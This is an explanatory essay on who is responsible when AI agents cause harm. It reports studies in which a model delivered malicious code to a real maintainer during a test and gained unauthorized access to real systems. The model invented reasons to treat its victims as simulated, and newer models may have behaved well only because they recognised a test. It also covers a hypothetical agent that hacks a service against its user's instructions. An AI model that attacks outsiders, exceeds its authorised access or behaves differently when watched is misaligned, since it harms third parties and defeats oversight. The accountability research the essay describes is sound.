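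AISI did not expect the agents to target real people. It had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit this quickly enough as models improved. It could have used the finer network controls that it already used in all its other evaluations. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) accepts that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

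Anthropic controlled the model's training but not the network or the instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. One took place in January 2026, six months before AISI's test, so Anthropic's records already contained a warning, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Whether Anthropic should have foreseen the July attack therefore depends partly on whether it should have searched its records sooner. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic first responded publicly by calling for a broader discussion of how to evaluate such agents safely.

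The model could have stopped and reported failure. Its excuse would be ignorance, since it described the people it was targeting as "personas" belonging to the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this excuse by replaying the run with simulated tools, starting just before the model submitted the code. They edited the summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise, then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

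With about four such edits, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and outside the task's scope. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every observed run. With those edits plus a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Information that changed the model's answers therefore did not change its actions. One could say that the model knew about the harm and went ahead, which would give it what stit logicians call informational responsibility. But perhaps no single belief guided both its answers and its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, although they had little information about that training. The replays are also evidence against the idea that the model responded to moral reasons, since an explicit prohibition usually stopped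 it and evidence of harm did not. Whoever writes the instructions therefore has much of the control.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred from a file meant for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid reason that Järviniemi and colleagues found favored the conclusion that allowed the model to continue. If a person reasoned this way, we would call it willful blindness and reject the excuse.

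They also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios to see how common the behavior was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
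| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

These rates weaken Matthias's premise that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do. Nobody could have predicted the exact messages Mythos 5 sent to the maintainer, but a simulated test of this kind could have shown beforehand that the agent was prone to attack outsiders.

The low rates for newer models may not be enough to answer Sarma. In one run, Opus 5 described such an attack as "categorically out of scope and not something I will do," which sounds like an absolute boundary. But the newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI cannot rule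 out that the models were cautious because they recognized a test. If that is why they were cautious, a developer who relies on these low rates could be surprised by what the same models do when they believe the situation is real.

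## How people and courts divide responsibility

Judges, jurors and customers have to decide who is responsible for a harm without a full causal model or agreed probabilities. Courts often rely on common sense to pick out a cause, so it matters how ordinary people judge cases involving AI agents. The law also has ways to divide a loss when some facts remain uncertain.

### Experiments with a bank hack

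Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with people from the UK and the US, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read a story in which a user and an AI system play a part in hacking hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. They rated, from 0 to 100, how much each party caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could foresee the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

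The stories varied in how much the AI decided:

- **Low AI agency.** The user tells the AI to make money by breaking into the accounts.
- **Medium AI agency.** The user asks it to "generate money quickly", and the AI chooses the hack.
- **High AI agency.** The user only mentions wanting money for a political campaign. The AI concludes that money would increase its own influence and hacks the bank.

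The table gives the average ratings, with causality first and blame second.

| Experiment | Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medium agency | 42 / 45 | 80 / 78 | |
| 2 | Low agency | 82 / 87 | 62 / 47 | |
| 2 | Medium agency | 51 / 50 | 80 / 74 | |
| 2 | High agency | 48 / 49 | 78 / 73 | |
| 3 | AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 84 / 87 | 56 / 57 | |
| 3 | AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 93 / 94 | 27 / 26 | |
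| 4 | Low agency, with a developer | 86 / 88 | 54 / 49 | 78 / 78 |
| 4 | Medium agency, with a developer | 38 / 36 | 73 / 68 | 82 / 82 |
| 5 | Low agency, AI in two parts | 89 / 93 | Model 52 / 48, tool 57 / 50 | |
| 5 | Medium agency, AI in two parts | 25 / 28 | Model 69 / 70, tool 78 / 79 | |

Participants mostly held responsible whoever chose the illegal means, and whether the AI had also chosen the goal made no significant difference. When one party ordered the hack and the other carried it out, participants rated the human more responsible in either role. Carro and Lagnado explain this by autonomy. A person can refuse an order, but people may see an AI that follows one as just a tool.

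The fourth experiment added the developer. In the low-agency story, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the medium-agency story, the developer had not tested the AI enough, and the user went shopping while the AI worked unsupervised. Participants blamed the developer about equally in both stories.

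At medium agency, participants gave the user a causal rating of 38 when the story included a developer, compared with 51 in the second experiment, and a blame rating of 36, compared with 50. Their ratings of the AI did not change significantly. At low agency, including a developer made no significant difference to the causal or blame ratings of either the user or the AI.

The user's political campaign may also explain the fall at medium agency, since the second experiment's story mentioned it and the fourth's did not. The first experiment's story also left out the campaign, and the user's ratings there were already 42 for causality and 45 for blame. Compared with that experiment, the developer's presence lowers the causal rating by only 4 points. But the fourth story added another failing by the user, a lack of supervision, which should have raised the ratings.

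The fifth experiment provides better evidence that adding parties lowers the user's causal rating. Its scenario described the AI as a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user's rating at medium agency was 25, well below its level in either earlier experiment, even though the user did the same thing.

Carro and Lagnado argue that these results count against a responsibility gap, because people readily hold developers responsible for what an autonomous AI does. However, the results only show that people will find someone to blame, which doesn't establish that anyone deserves the blame.

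### Judging a human and an AI who take turns

In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg studied a sequence with more steps than the bank story. Fifty participants watched 16 simulated car trips that all ended in a late arrival at work. The human in the car knew about road closures but not current traffic, and the AI knew about traffic but not closures. At some point the AI asked who should drive the rest of the way, and the human decided.

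The model predicts the human's responsibility from two probabilities. *E* is the probability that the human would have made the other decision, given what they believed at the time. *S* is the probability that the other decision would have led to an on-time arrival. Both probabilities come from simulations of how the two would drive.

responsibility = a + bE + cS + dES

Tsirtsis and colleagues fitted the weights a, b, c and d to the participants' answers. The last term lets a missed success count for more when the human had good reason to make the other decision.

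The trips came in pairs with the same drive and the same decisions, differing only in traffic on a road the car did not take. The alternative decision would therefore have succeeded in one trip and failed in the other. Participants rated the human about 6 points more responsible when the alternative would have succeeded, but the range of uncertainty, from −1 to 14, includes zero.

Across the 16 trips, the full model's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the average ratings of the human, compared with 0.38 for a simpler model that counted only how long the human had been driving. For ratings of the AI, driving time alone did better, with a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.64 for a model based on whether the pair would have succeeded without the AI's help. But individual participants differed widely. Driving time was the best predictor of ratings of the human for 21 of the 50 participants,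 and the full model was best for only three.

### Comparison with the formal measures

These judgments share several features with the formal accounts. Participants considered what would have happened otherwise and what the human could reasonably have expected, both of which are part of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blameworthiness. They did not divide a fixed total, since the three causal ratings at medium agency in the fourth experiment add up to 193. But a party's rating could still fall when the story included more parties, as a Shapley share can.

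People's judgments and the formal measures also differ in ways that are hard to reconcile. At low agency in the second experiment, participants thought the user and the AI were about equally necessary for the losses, rating their likelihood at 24 without the user and 22 without the AI. A measure based only on how much the losses depended on each party would give the two similar scores, but participants rated the user 20 points higher as a cause. Participants also rated a human and an AI differently for the same act, whereas the formal measures give equal scores to parties with the same options, effects and beliefs. None of those measures includes time in control, which predicted ratings of the AI in the driving study almost perfectly.

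Even a close match with people's blame ratings would not show that a measure is right. If we leave out the AI's rating in the medium-agency story with a developer and rescale the others to total 100 percent, the user gets 31 percent of the blame and the developer 69. This is close to the 36 and 64 percent in the deleted-records case when the developer inherits the agent's share. But the low-agency ratings, rescaled the same way, give the user 53 percent and the developer 47, and neither story is about a deleted folder.

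Carro and Lagnado describe how people judge, and do not claim that people judge well. If ordinary opinion settled who is responsible, we would have to accept that an AI's responsibility depends on how long it drove. Opinion surveys are more useful for predicting what a jury will do or which verdicts the public will find unfair.

### Legal ways to divide a loss

Only the developer and the user can pay damages. Suppose the deleted records belonged to a customer and were worth $10,000, and a court finds the developer 64 percent at fault and the user 36 percent.

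| Device | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative fault | Each party bears the loss in proportion to its fault | The developer pays $6,400 and the user $3,600 |
| Joint and several liability | The victim can collect everything from any liable party, which can then seek contributions from the others | The developer pays $10,000 and tries to recover $3,600 from the user |
| Proportional damages | A party pays the loss multiplied by the probability that it caused it | If the probability is 0.4, the developer pays $4,000 |
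| Strict liability | A party pays without proof that it was at fault | The developer pays $10,000 even if it had taken every reasonable precaution |
| Presumption of causation | The court assumes a causal link unless the defendant disproves it | If the evidence is evenly balanced, the developer pays $10,000 instead of nothing |

The first two rules differ most when one party cannot pay. If the user is bankrupt, the customer gets $6,400 when each party owes only its own part, and $10,000 under joint and several liability. Choosing between the rules therefore means deciding whether the victim or the other wrongdoer should bear the risk of the bankruptcy.

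Under proportional damages, as in the example of Joe's insecticide, what a party pays over many cases matches the harm it caused. The usual civil standard does not produce this match because it requires a claimant to show that causation is more likely than not. If confirmation would have prevented 40 of 100 similar losses but nobody can tell which, each claimant can show only a 40% chance of causation. The developer therefore pays nothing, although its choice not to require confirmation caused losses of $400,000.

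Proportional damages work less well when several choices were each necessary for the harm. In the deleted-records case, if the folder was in use, the user's choice was certainly a cause, and the probability that at least one of the missing safeguards would have worked is 0.995. The user would owe $10,000 and the developer $9,950, which together is almost twice the loss. The court would still need a rule for dividing the loss, such as the Shapley value, which *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* applies to successive wrongdoers.

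The problem does not arise when just one of several parties caused the harm. Under market-share liability, as *Beyond Market Share Liability* explains, a victim who cannot identify the maker of a harmful product recovers part of the loss from each possible maker. Suppose two companies' agents had access to the folder, no log shows which one deleted it, and the first company runs 70 percent of such agents. The first company would owe $7,000 of the $10,000 loss, and the second would owe $3,000.

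Courts have applied this rule to very few products because they require the products to be interchangeable, and AI agents usually are not. If the second company's agents were three times as likely to delete a folder in use, the fair division would be about $4,400 and $5,600, but someone would have to measure the two rates to calculate it.

### The case for partial liability

Most of these devices share a feature of tort law, the law of civil wrongs: a defendant is either fully liable for a loss or not liable at all. In *Partial Liability*, Kaiserman (2017) objects that defendants should be liable only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to causing the loss. He reasons that tort law is a system of corrective justice, in which wrongdoers repair what they have done. On this view, a wrongdoer who pays for all of a loss that also had other causes repairs more than his own part.

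In one of Kaiserman's examples, drunkenness and a rainstorm both contribute to a harm. The associated probabilities are 0.9 for the drunkenness and 0.2 for the rain, and each cause's contribution is its share of their sum. The drunkenness therefore contributed 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, and the rain about 0.18, so a drunk defendant would owe about 82 percent of the loss. Unlike the reduction under proportional damages, this one does not reflect doubt about whether the drunkenness was a cause.

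No one can be sued for the rain's share of the harm, so the victim bears the remaining 18 percent despite having done nothing wrong. A defender of full liability can reply that if the harm would not have happened without the drunkenness, the drunk person should bear that 18 percent rather than the victim. The reply seems strong when the defendant knowingly took a risk that depended on the weather.

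Under partial liability, a court must also decide which facts count as causes. In the deleted-records case, the loss depended on the folder being in use. The developer and the user can ask the court to reduce their liability for bad luck only if that fact counts as a cause, like the rain, rather than as part of the background. Treating it as background seems fairer, because the safeguards were meant for the possibility that a folder was in use.

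### The European Union's directive

European law, by contrast, protects the victim's claim to the full amount. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, including software, without proof of fault. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market or enter service from that date, while older products remain under the 1985 directive.

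The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules make this easier:

- **Evidence.** A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Typical damage.** If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically goes with the defect, the court presumes the causal link.
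- **Technical complexity.** If proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes the rest.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so it may not help much if a developer has deleted its logs.

Suppose the lost folder held a private person's family records, and a court finds the agent defective because it deletes files without asking. Lost files are typical damage from such a defect, so the court would presume that the defect caused the loss. The developer would have to show that the records would have been lost even if the agent had asked, which is hard if users notice the problem nine times in ten when asked.

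The amount the developer then owes depends on whose records they were. If they belonged to the user, the court may reduce the damages for the user's fault. A 36 percent reduction would lower $10,000 to $6,400, although the directive contains no formula. If they belonged to a friend of the user, the developer owes the friend the full $10,000, because a third party's contribution does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. National law governs any claim by the developer against the user.

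If an application contains another company's model and a defect in that model makes the application defective, both companies can be liable for the whole loss. Neither can avoid this through its terms of use. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defense. Where the defense remains, the victim bears the loss from such a defect.

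The European Union's rules would not have helped PocketOS, even if they had applied in April 2026. They compensate only natural persons and exclude data used for professional purposes. A business that loses its records to an AI agent has to rely on its contracts and other national law.

### Singapore's discussion paper

Singapore's product liability laws do not cover losses from AI. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, a discussion paper that the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in May 2026, sets out the views of more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives. Most of them thought that existing contract and negligence law could deal with many cases, but that victims would find it difficult and expensive to prove their claims.

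They tested this on a hypothetical case in which a user, Alice, tells her personal assistant agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. She has told it to ask before taking any high-impact action. The cloud service that holds her details is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it. The hack prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers have their identities stolen. The agent's written reasoning shows that it would normally have asked Alice, but it assumed she was asleep and that the class would soon be full.

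The group considered what each party controlled:

| Party | What it could have done |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclose its remaining weaknesses |
| Provider of the browser tool | Block harmful sites |
| Company that built the agent | Test the agent and add ways for people to oversee it |
| Alice | Give careful instructions and monitor the agent |

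A list like this shows what each party could have done differently, but not how much difference it would have made. The agent's written reasoning, if accurate, gives a little evidence about this in Alice's case. The agent disregarded her instruction, so a better-worded one would probably not have stopped it, and any weakness in her wording was probably not a but-for cause of the harm.

The group's hardest question was who should pay if everyone took reasonable care. Negligence law requires the *type* of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happens. A company that deploys a trading agent can foresee financial losses even if it cannot foresee that the agent will steal. But a break-in may be too far removed from a personal assistant's ordinary work, in which case Alice's victims may recover nothing.

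Strict liability would avoid this result. Under one version, a designated company would compensate the victims first and could then recover contributions from the others according to how much control each had. Some members of the group worried that users would become careless if they never had to pay. In the deleted-records case, the developer would then have a reason to turn confirmation on, but the user would have no reason to choose read-only access. The group did not recommend either system.

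IMDA also discusses *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a case about a trading program that followed fixed rules. Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, had failed to update security credentials, so its system lost access to outside market prices. B2C2's program then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake and that B2C2 had known it.

The Singapore court held the companies to the trades their programs had made. The majority judged B2C2's knowledge by the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the program, and he had not known of any mistake. One judge disagreed and would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen the price as an obvious error, but under either test one party bears the whole loss.

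The majority's test suits a program whose decisions all follow from its author's rules, but it fits an AI agent poorly. An agent might recognize that a price is a mistake and exploit it, even though nobody at the company had considered the possibility. The company could then keep the profit because its programmers knew nothing. The dissenting judge's test avoids this result but makes trades less certain, since their validity would depend on what a court later considers commercially reasonable.

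## Auditing an agent's record after a harm

Before anyone can divide a loss, someone has to find out what happened in the run that led to it. An auditor usually starts with the trace, looking first for the decisive step, where the run went wrong, and then for the party responsible for that step. Researchers have worked mostly on finding the step, which developers also need to do when they repair an agent.

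### Finding the decisive step

The usual test of such methods is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by systems of cooperating AI agents. Human annotators marked the decisive step in each run and the agent that took it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 126 of the runs have at most ten steps, while the other 58 average 52.

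Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, state the benchmark's definition formally. Take a failed run, replace the action at step t with a feasible correct one, keep everything before it, and let the system continue. If the run now succeeds, step t is a decisive error, and the decisive step is the earliest of these:

t* = min {t : correcting the action at step t makes the run succeed}

This is a but-for test in which later steps can react to the change. Suppose the trace in the deleted-records case has four steps. The agent lists the folders, decides that one is unused, deletes it, and reports that it has freed the storage. A check at the second or third step would probably have saved the records, so the second step, the earlier of the two, is decisive. But the agent could also have saved them at the first step by refusing the task, so annotators have to judge which steps were errors.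 Anyone applying stit logic has to make a similar judgment about which options were reasonable.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step from the origin of a failure, which is the earliest step at which the situation went wrong in a way that led to the failure. If a faulty tool left the folder off a list of active folders at the first step, the failure originated there, even though the agent made its first mistake at the second step.

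In 2025, the best methods asked a language model to read the trace and identify the agent and step at fault. They found the right agent in 53.5 percent of runs but the exact step in only 14.2 percent, according to *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026). Newer models do little better if they only read the whole trace once. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent models this way, and they found the exact step in 15 to 18 percent of runs.

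DeFA itself reached 52.7 percent with one of the same models, the best recent result on all 184 runs. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had reported 50.0 percent two months earlier. In *SIRCA*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) have since reported relative gains of 37 percent on the short runs and 14 percent on the long ones over the strongest methods they compared.

DeFA first maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent compared it with a second ranking at step 16, and step 19 gave the wrong count of films on both lists. The table was correct, but the second agent had left out one film, so DeFA identified step 16 as the source of the error.

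The improvement is smaller if the auditor only needs to know roughly where to look. DeFA came within three steps of the marked step in 71.7 percent of runs, compared with 68.5 percent for the same model reading the trace once. A window of three steps on either side covers most of a ten-step run.

These scores measure agreement with the annotators. Du and Chen point out that the Who&When runs are static logs, so nobody can rerun them to test whether correcting the marked step would have helped. They also found that in 58.7 percent of the runs, an agent other than the marked culprit had the role of verifying or coordinating the work but stayed silent through the decisive error. A benchmark that marks one culprit per run leaves out such omissions.

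Who&When Pro, a later benchmark, inserts a known error into each run to make the labels more certain. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step in 90.9 percent of those runs, but in only 27.1 percent of the runs in TraceElephant, a benchmark of naturally occurring failures. Part of the difference comes from length, since Who&When Pro had about 6 candidate steps per run and TraceElephant had 27. Inserted errors may also be easier to recognize. Someone auditing a real incident should expect accuracy closer to the lower figure.

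### Rerunning a step

An auditor who can run the agent again has better evidence than one who can only read the trace. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that reads a message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The third step carries out the harm, but the agent made the decision in the second.

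To find that decision, Shah's program keeps everything before a given step, has the same model choose that step again, and lets the agent continue to the end. It repeats this many times and calculates

effect of a step = 1 − share of reruns that end in harm

Suppose an auditor reruns the deleted-records case 100 times from each step, using a copy of the folder. The 1 stands for the actual run, which ended in harm.

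| Rerun starts at | Reruns that end in a loss | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the folders | 40 | 0.60 |
| 2. Decide that the folder is unused | 45 | 0.55 |
| 3. Delete the folder | 100 | 0 |
| 4. Report the result | 100 | 0 |

The first step has the largest effect, but only because restarting the agent there also gives it another chance at the second step. Shah therefore uses a *point-of-commitment* rule, which selects the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. Here that is the second step, after which the agent never changed its decision.

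The rule's result depends on the number of reruns. If the agent reconsiders at the third step once in 100 runs, an auditor who does 20 reruns will usually miss this, while one who does 10,000 will detect it and place the point of commitment at the deletion itself. An auditor can avoid this by deciding in advance how large an effect has to be to matter.

More seriously, the method compares the agent only with its own usual behavior. An agent that deletes such folders without a check in every run has an effect of 0 at every step, and so has no point of commitment. Yet it is more dangerous than an agent that does so half the time. The fault then lies in the agent as a whole. Shah's program might reveal such a fault through the other changes it can make, which are replacing the model, changing a tool's result, editing the history or forcing a particular action.

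Rerunning one step at a time also miscounts when two steps cause harm only together. Shah tested this on an artificial three-step model in which harm occurs only if the first two steps both go wrong. The total effect to divide was 0.91, which implies that each of these steps goes wrong 30 percent of the time when chosen again, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Rerunning from the first step chooses both again and has an effect of 0.91, while rerunning from the second chooses only the second again and has an effect of 0.7. These effects add up to 1.61, far more than the total.

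Shah solves this with the Shapley value, this time dividing the harm among steps instead of parties. If both steps are chosen again, the chance of harm is 0.09. Holding one of them at its actual, faulty action raises the chance to 0.3, and holding the other as well raises it to 1. Whichever step is held first therefore adds 0.21 and the other adds 0.7, so each step averages 0.455 over the two orders. Shah's program, which estimates these values from random samples, gave 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, about 0 for the third, and a total of 0.909.

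The test shows that the program calculates correctly when the causal structure is known, but not how well it finds the cause of a real failure. The two rules also give different results for this model, since the point of commitment is the second step alone, while the Shapley value divides the harm equally between the first two steps.

### Replacing a step with a better one

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests each step of a failed run by correcting it. A language model that knows the run failed proposes three small corrections for each step. A program substitutes each correction and works through the later steps again. The step scores 1 if at least one correction turns failure into success, and 0 otherwise.

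In the deleted-records case, CausalFlow would score both the second and third steps 1, because it requires only that something better was possible, and the agent could have checked the folder at either step. Causal Agent Replay gives the third step an effect of 0, because it measures how often this agent would have done something better at that point.

Bonagiri and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, programming, web search and medical questions, and repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs. In most of the repaired runs, only one or two steps scored 1. However, the model proposing the corrections had access to the right answer. Without that access, results fell by 21 percentage points on a set of hard search questions where the method had repaired 21.9 percent of the failures. A correction that depends on the right answer can show that a step mattered, but not that the agent could have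 known better. It would be unfair to blame the agent for deleting a folder if it could only have learned that the folder was in use by seeing the records disappear.

The method is based on Halpern and Pearl's idea of causation but leaves out much of their definition. It changes one step at a time and does not hold other events at their actual values. Suppose again that a nightly script would have deleted the folder anyway. If the rerun continues past midnight, no correction saves the records, so every step scores 0, even though Halpern's modified definition still counts the agent's deletion as a cause.

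### Scoring steps without labels

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' method, SOAP, scores the steps of a failed run without changing the run. It needs a collection of failed runs but no labels marking the decisive step in each. An open-weight language model reads the runs, and the program records the model's internal activity at each step. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so the program can use these recordings to find common patterns. It gives a high score to a step that fits a selected group of these patterns poorly.

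Later steps often look stranger than the original mistake, because they contain error messages and failed attempts to recover. SOAP corrects for this with the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model draws on each earlier step when it reads a later one. For each step, the program calculates

final score = own score + γ × weighted average score of later steps

where the weights come from attention and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. An early step thus gains if suspicious later steps relied on it. On the short Who&When runs, the correction raised accuracy from 39.2 to 47.6 percent. Accuracy on the long runs was 34.5 percent.

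The method still depends partly on labels, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labeled runs to choose γ and other settings. It also measures how unusual a step is, so it can miss a harmful step that is common. If agents routinely delete folders without checking them, the step that destroyed the records may not stand out.

| Method | Definition of cause | Main departure from that definition |
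|---|---|---|
| Who&When labels | But-for cause | Only the earliest error counts, and annotators have to imagine the correction |
| Causal Agent Replay, point of commitment | An action that made harm more likely | The comparison is with the agent's usual behavior, and only the latest such step counts |
| Causal Agent Replay, Shapley value | A share of the added risk | The shares belong to steps, so the developer and the user have none |
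| CausalFlow | But-for cause | A model chooses which alternatives to try |
| SOAP | None | The score predicts where annotators would place the error |

### The limits of reruns

An exact copy of the agent may not repeat what it did. Shah notes that hosted language models can give different answers to the same input even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because the arithmetic depends slightly on how many requests the server handles together.

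The agent's environment can also behave differently when a run is restored from a saved point. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a test environment at 24 points, restored each saved copy and compared what followed with the original run. They replaced the language model with a fixed program, so any difference had to come from the environment. The environment's tools failed at random, and the restored copies diverged from the original in 9 of 24 cases at a 5 percent failure rate and in 20 of 24 at 20 percent. The copies always agreed with each other, so comparing only the copies would have hidden the problem.

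The saved copies lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. After Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position too, every copy matched the original run. The final result was the same in all cases, so the experiment does not show that such mismatches lead auditors to the wrong cause. But none of the rerun methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed, including Causal Agent Replay, reported how closely its reruns matched the original.

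An auditor doesn't need an exact match to estimate how often an agent loses records under a vague instruction and under a clear one, as long as the reruns have the same probabilities as the original system. But those rates don't determine whether a clear instruction would have saved the records in the original incident, since several causal models fit the same rates. Reusing the original random numbers would help only if the auditor could match them to decisions in the new run, which Shah points out is hard once the two conversations have diverged.

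Many real actions also cannot be repeated safely. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions sending an email and deleting a file as irreversible actions that rule out repeated trials. Shah used simulated tools and excluded real ones with side effects. In the deleted-records case, an auditor could make a substitute folder with the same name and dates, but would also have to recreate whatever relied on the original, because a check would have looked for that.

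Editing an agent's history can create a situation that could never have occurred. Suppose an agent deletes one folder by mistake and then a second. To test whether the first mistake led to the second, an auditor might remove the first from the conversation and let the agent continue. If the first folder is still missing from the disk, the agent's history now has no record of why. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose going back to a point before the mistake, or changing the history and the environment together.

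If the run cannot be repeated, a language model can predict what a correction would have done. SIRCA relies entirely on such predictions, and CausalFlow uses them where it cannot execute the later steps. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 predicted repairs by hand in each of two web-browsing tests, and found that 91 percent were correct in one and 86 percent in the other. That may be accurate enough for a developer looking for bugs, but a party facing a large claim could reasonably object that the evidence is only another model's prediction.

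### From the step to the party

Even an auditor who could always find the decisive step would not know from it who was responsible. Who&When attributes each failure to the agent that took the marked step. In the deleted-records case, the user granted write access and the developer left confirmation off before the first step of the trace, so neither choice can be marked as the decisive step. The AI agent would therefore receive all the responsibility, although its Shapley share is 33 percent.

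An auditor can include these choices by rerunning the agent with read-only access or with confirmation turned on. In the confirmation test, people or a model of them must answer the agent's requests, because the agent made no such requests in the original run and the trace therefore contains no answers.

Even then, the auditor knows only what difference the default made. The trace does not record why the developer chose it. Perhaps the developer's tests had shown that users approved every request without reading it, and the developer relied on a clear warning instead. Perhaps the tests had shown that one run in five would lose records, and the developer hid this to avoid a delay. Or perhaps nobody ran any tests. The trace and the causal effect would be the same in all three cases, but the developer would deserve very different amounts of blame.

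The record also doesn't show whether the user read a warning and ignored it or never received one. Finding out requires records from outside the run.

| Record | What it could show in the deleted-records case |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, agent and settings | Which agent to rerun, and whether confirmation was off by default |
| Permissions | Who granted write access, and whether read-only access was available |
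| Delegations | Who gave the agent its task, and with what limits |
| Warnings | Whether the developer told the user that the agent may delete folders without a check |
| Test results and design decisions | What the developer knew about the risk, and why it left confirmation off |

The last two records matter most for blame, and the developer controls both. A developer with something to hide has a reason not to keep them unless missing records count against it, as they can under the European Union's presumptions about defective products.

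### Records that can survive a dispute

A party facing liability may also change the evidence, which Du and Chen's Audita is designed to prevent. Each party or agent signs its messages, cites the earlier messages it is acting on and states the effect it intends. The system seals the messages into a record that nobody can change without being noticed, and all the parties hold the same seal.

If harm occurs, the program first removes commands that had no effect on the outcome, then looks for causes under Halpern's modified definition and calculates Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility. It reruns the system to confirm each cause. Its report separates four questions from negligence law: whether a party had a duty, whether it broke that duty, whether the breach made a difference, and how much harm followed. Unlike the single-step methods, the program can include a missing action, such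 as a check an agent had a duty to perform but didn't.

Du and Chen tested Audita on simulated factory accidents and on agents solving mathematics problems together. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita blamed no one, while language models reading the record always blamed someone, even when explicitly allowed to answer "none". On the mathematics problems, Audita's error in assigning responsibility was 0.16, compared with 0.59 for a language model and 0.22 for Shapley values. These comparisons give Audita an advantage, because Du and Chen calculated the correct answers with the same kind of definition that Audita uses. On the Who&When logs, which do not allow reruns, a reduced version of Audita found the exact step in 32.1 percent of cases, about as often as language models reading the logs.

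In another test, dishonest insiders arranged events so that an innocent party actually became a cause of the harm. They succeeded in all 600 trials, but Audita never found the innocent party culpable, because that party had broken no registered duty. This protection depends heavily on who writes the duties. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of conduct, keeping the facts fixed, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8 percent of cases. If the developer in the deleted-records case writes the list of duties and leaves out any duty to require confirmation, Audita will record the developer's choice as a cause but not as a fault.

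Audita's guarantees also assume that the auditor can rerun the system exactly, that the parties influence one another only through recorded messages, and that nobody has stolen a signing key. Auditors can rarely rerun hosted models exactly, so Audita can offer only statistical evidence for them. When Du and Chen moved 31 percent of the coordination outside the record, Audita could not detect some of the responsibility, but it still did not identify an innocent party as responsible.

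### Evidence of what each party knew

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that developers should build such records into agents from the start. By provenance they mean evidence that links a harm to the components that produced it and to the parties behind those components. It should cover each party's causal contribution, which they define as

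Pr(harm in the actual run) − Pr(harm without the party's relevant decisions)

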